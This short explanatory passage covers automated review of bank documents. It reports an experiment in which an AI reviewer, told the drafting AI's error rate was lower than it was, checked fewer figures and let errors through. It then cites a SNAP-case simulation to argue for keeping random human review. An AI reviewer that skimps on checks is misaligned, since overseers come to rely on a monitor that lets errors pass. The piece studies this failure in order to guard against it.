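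Automated checks are cheap where an answer is easy to verify, such as whether figures add up or match the source document. But AI reviewers, like human ones, can check too little. Lijo had one AI check another's financial briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of nine figures than when he gave it the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. Banks should therefore run seeded tests on automated reviewers as well as on people.

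Automated monitoring also can't flag a kind of error it doesn't recognise. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of US food-benefit cases. When the AI detected all the errors it could recognise, reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate, and adding ordinary review of other cases raised the number to 27. With weaker detection, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. The simulation used assumed detection rates and its results are a poor guide to costs at a bank, but they support keeping some human review of randomly chosen cases that no automated check has flagged.
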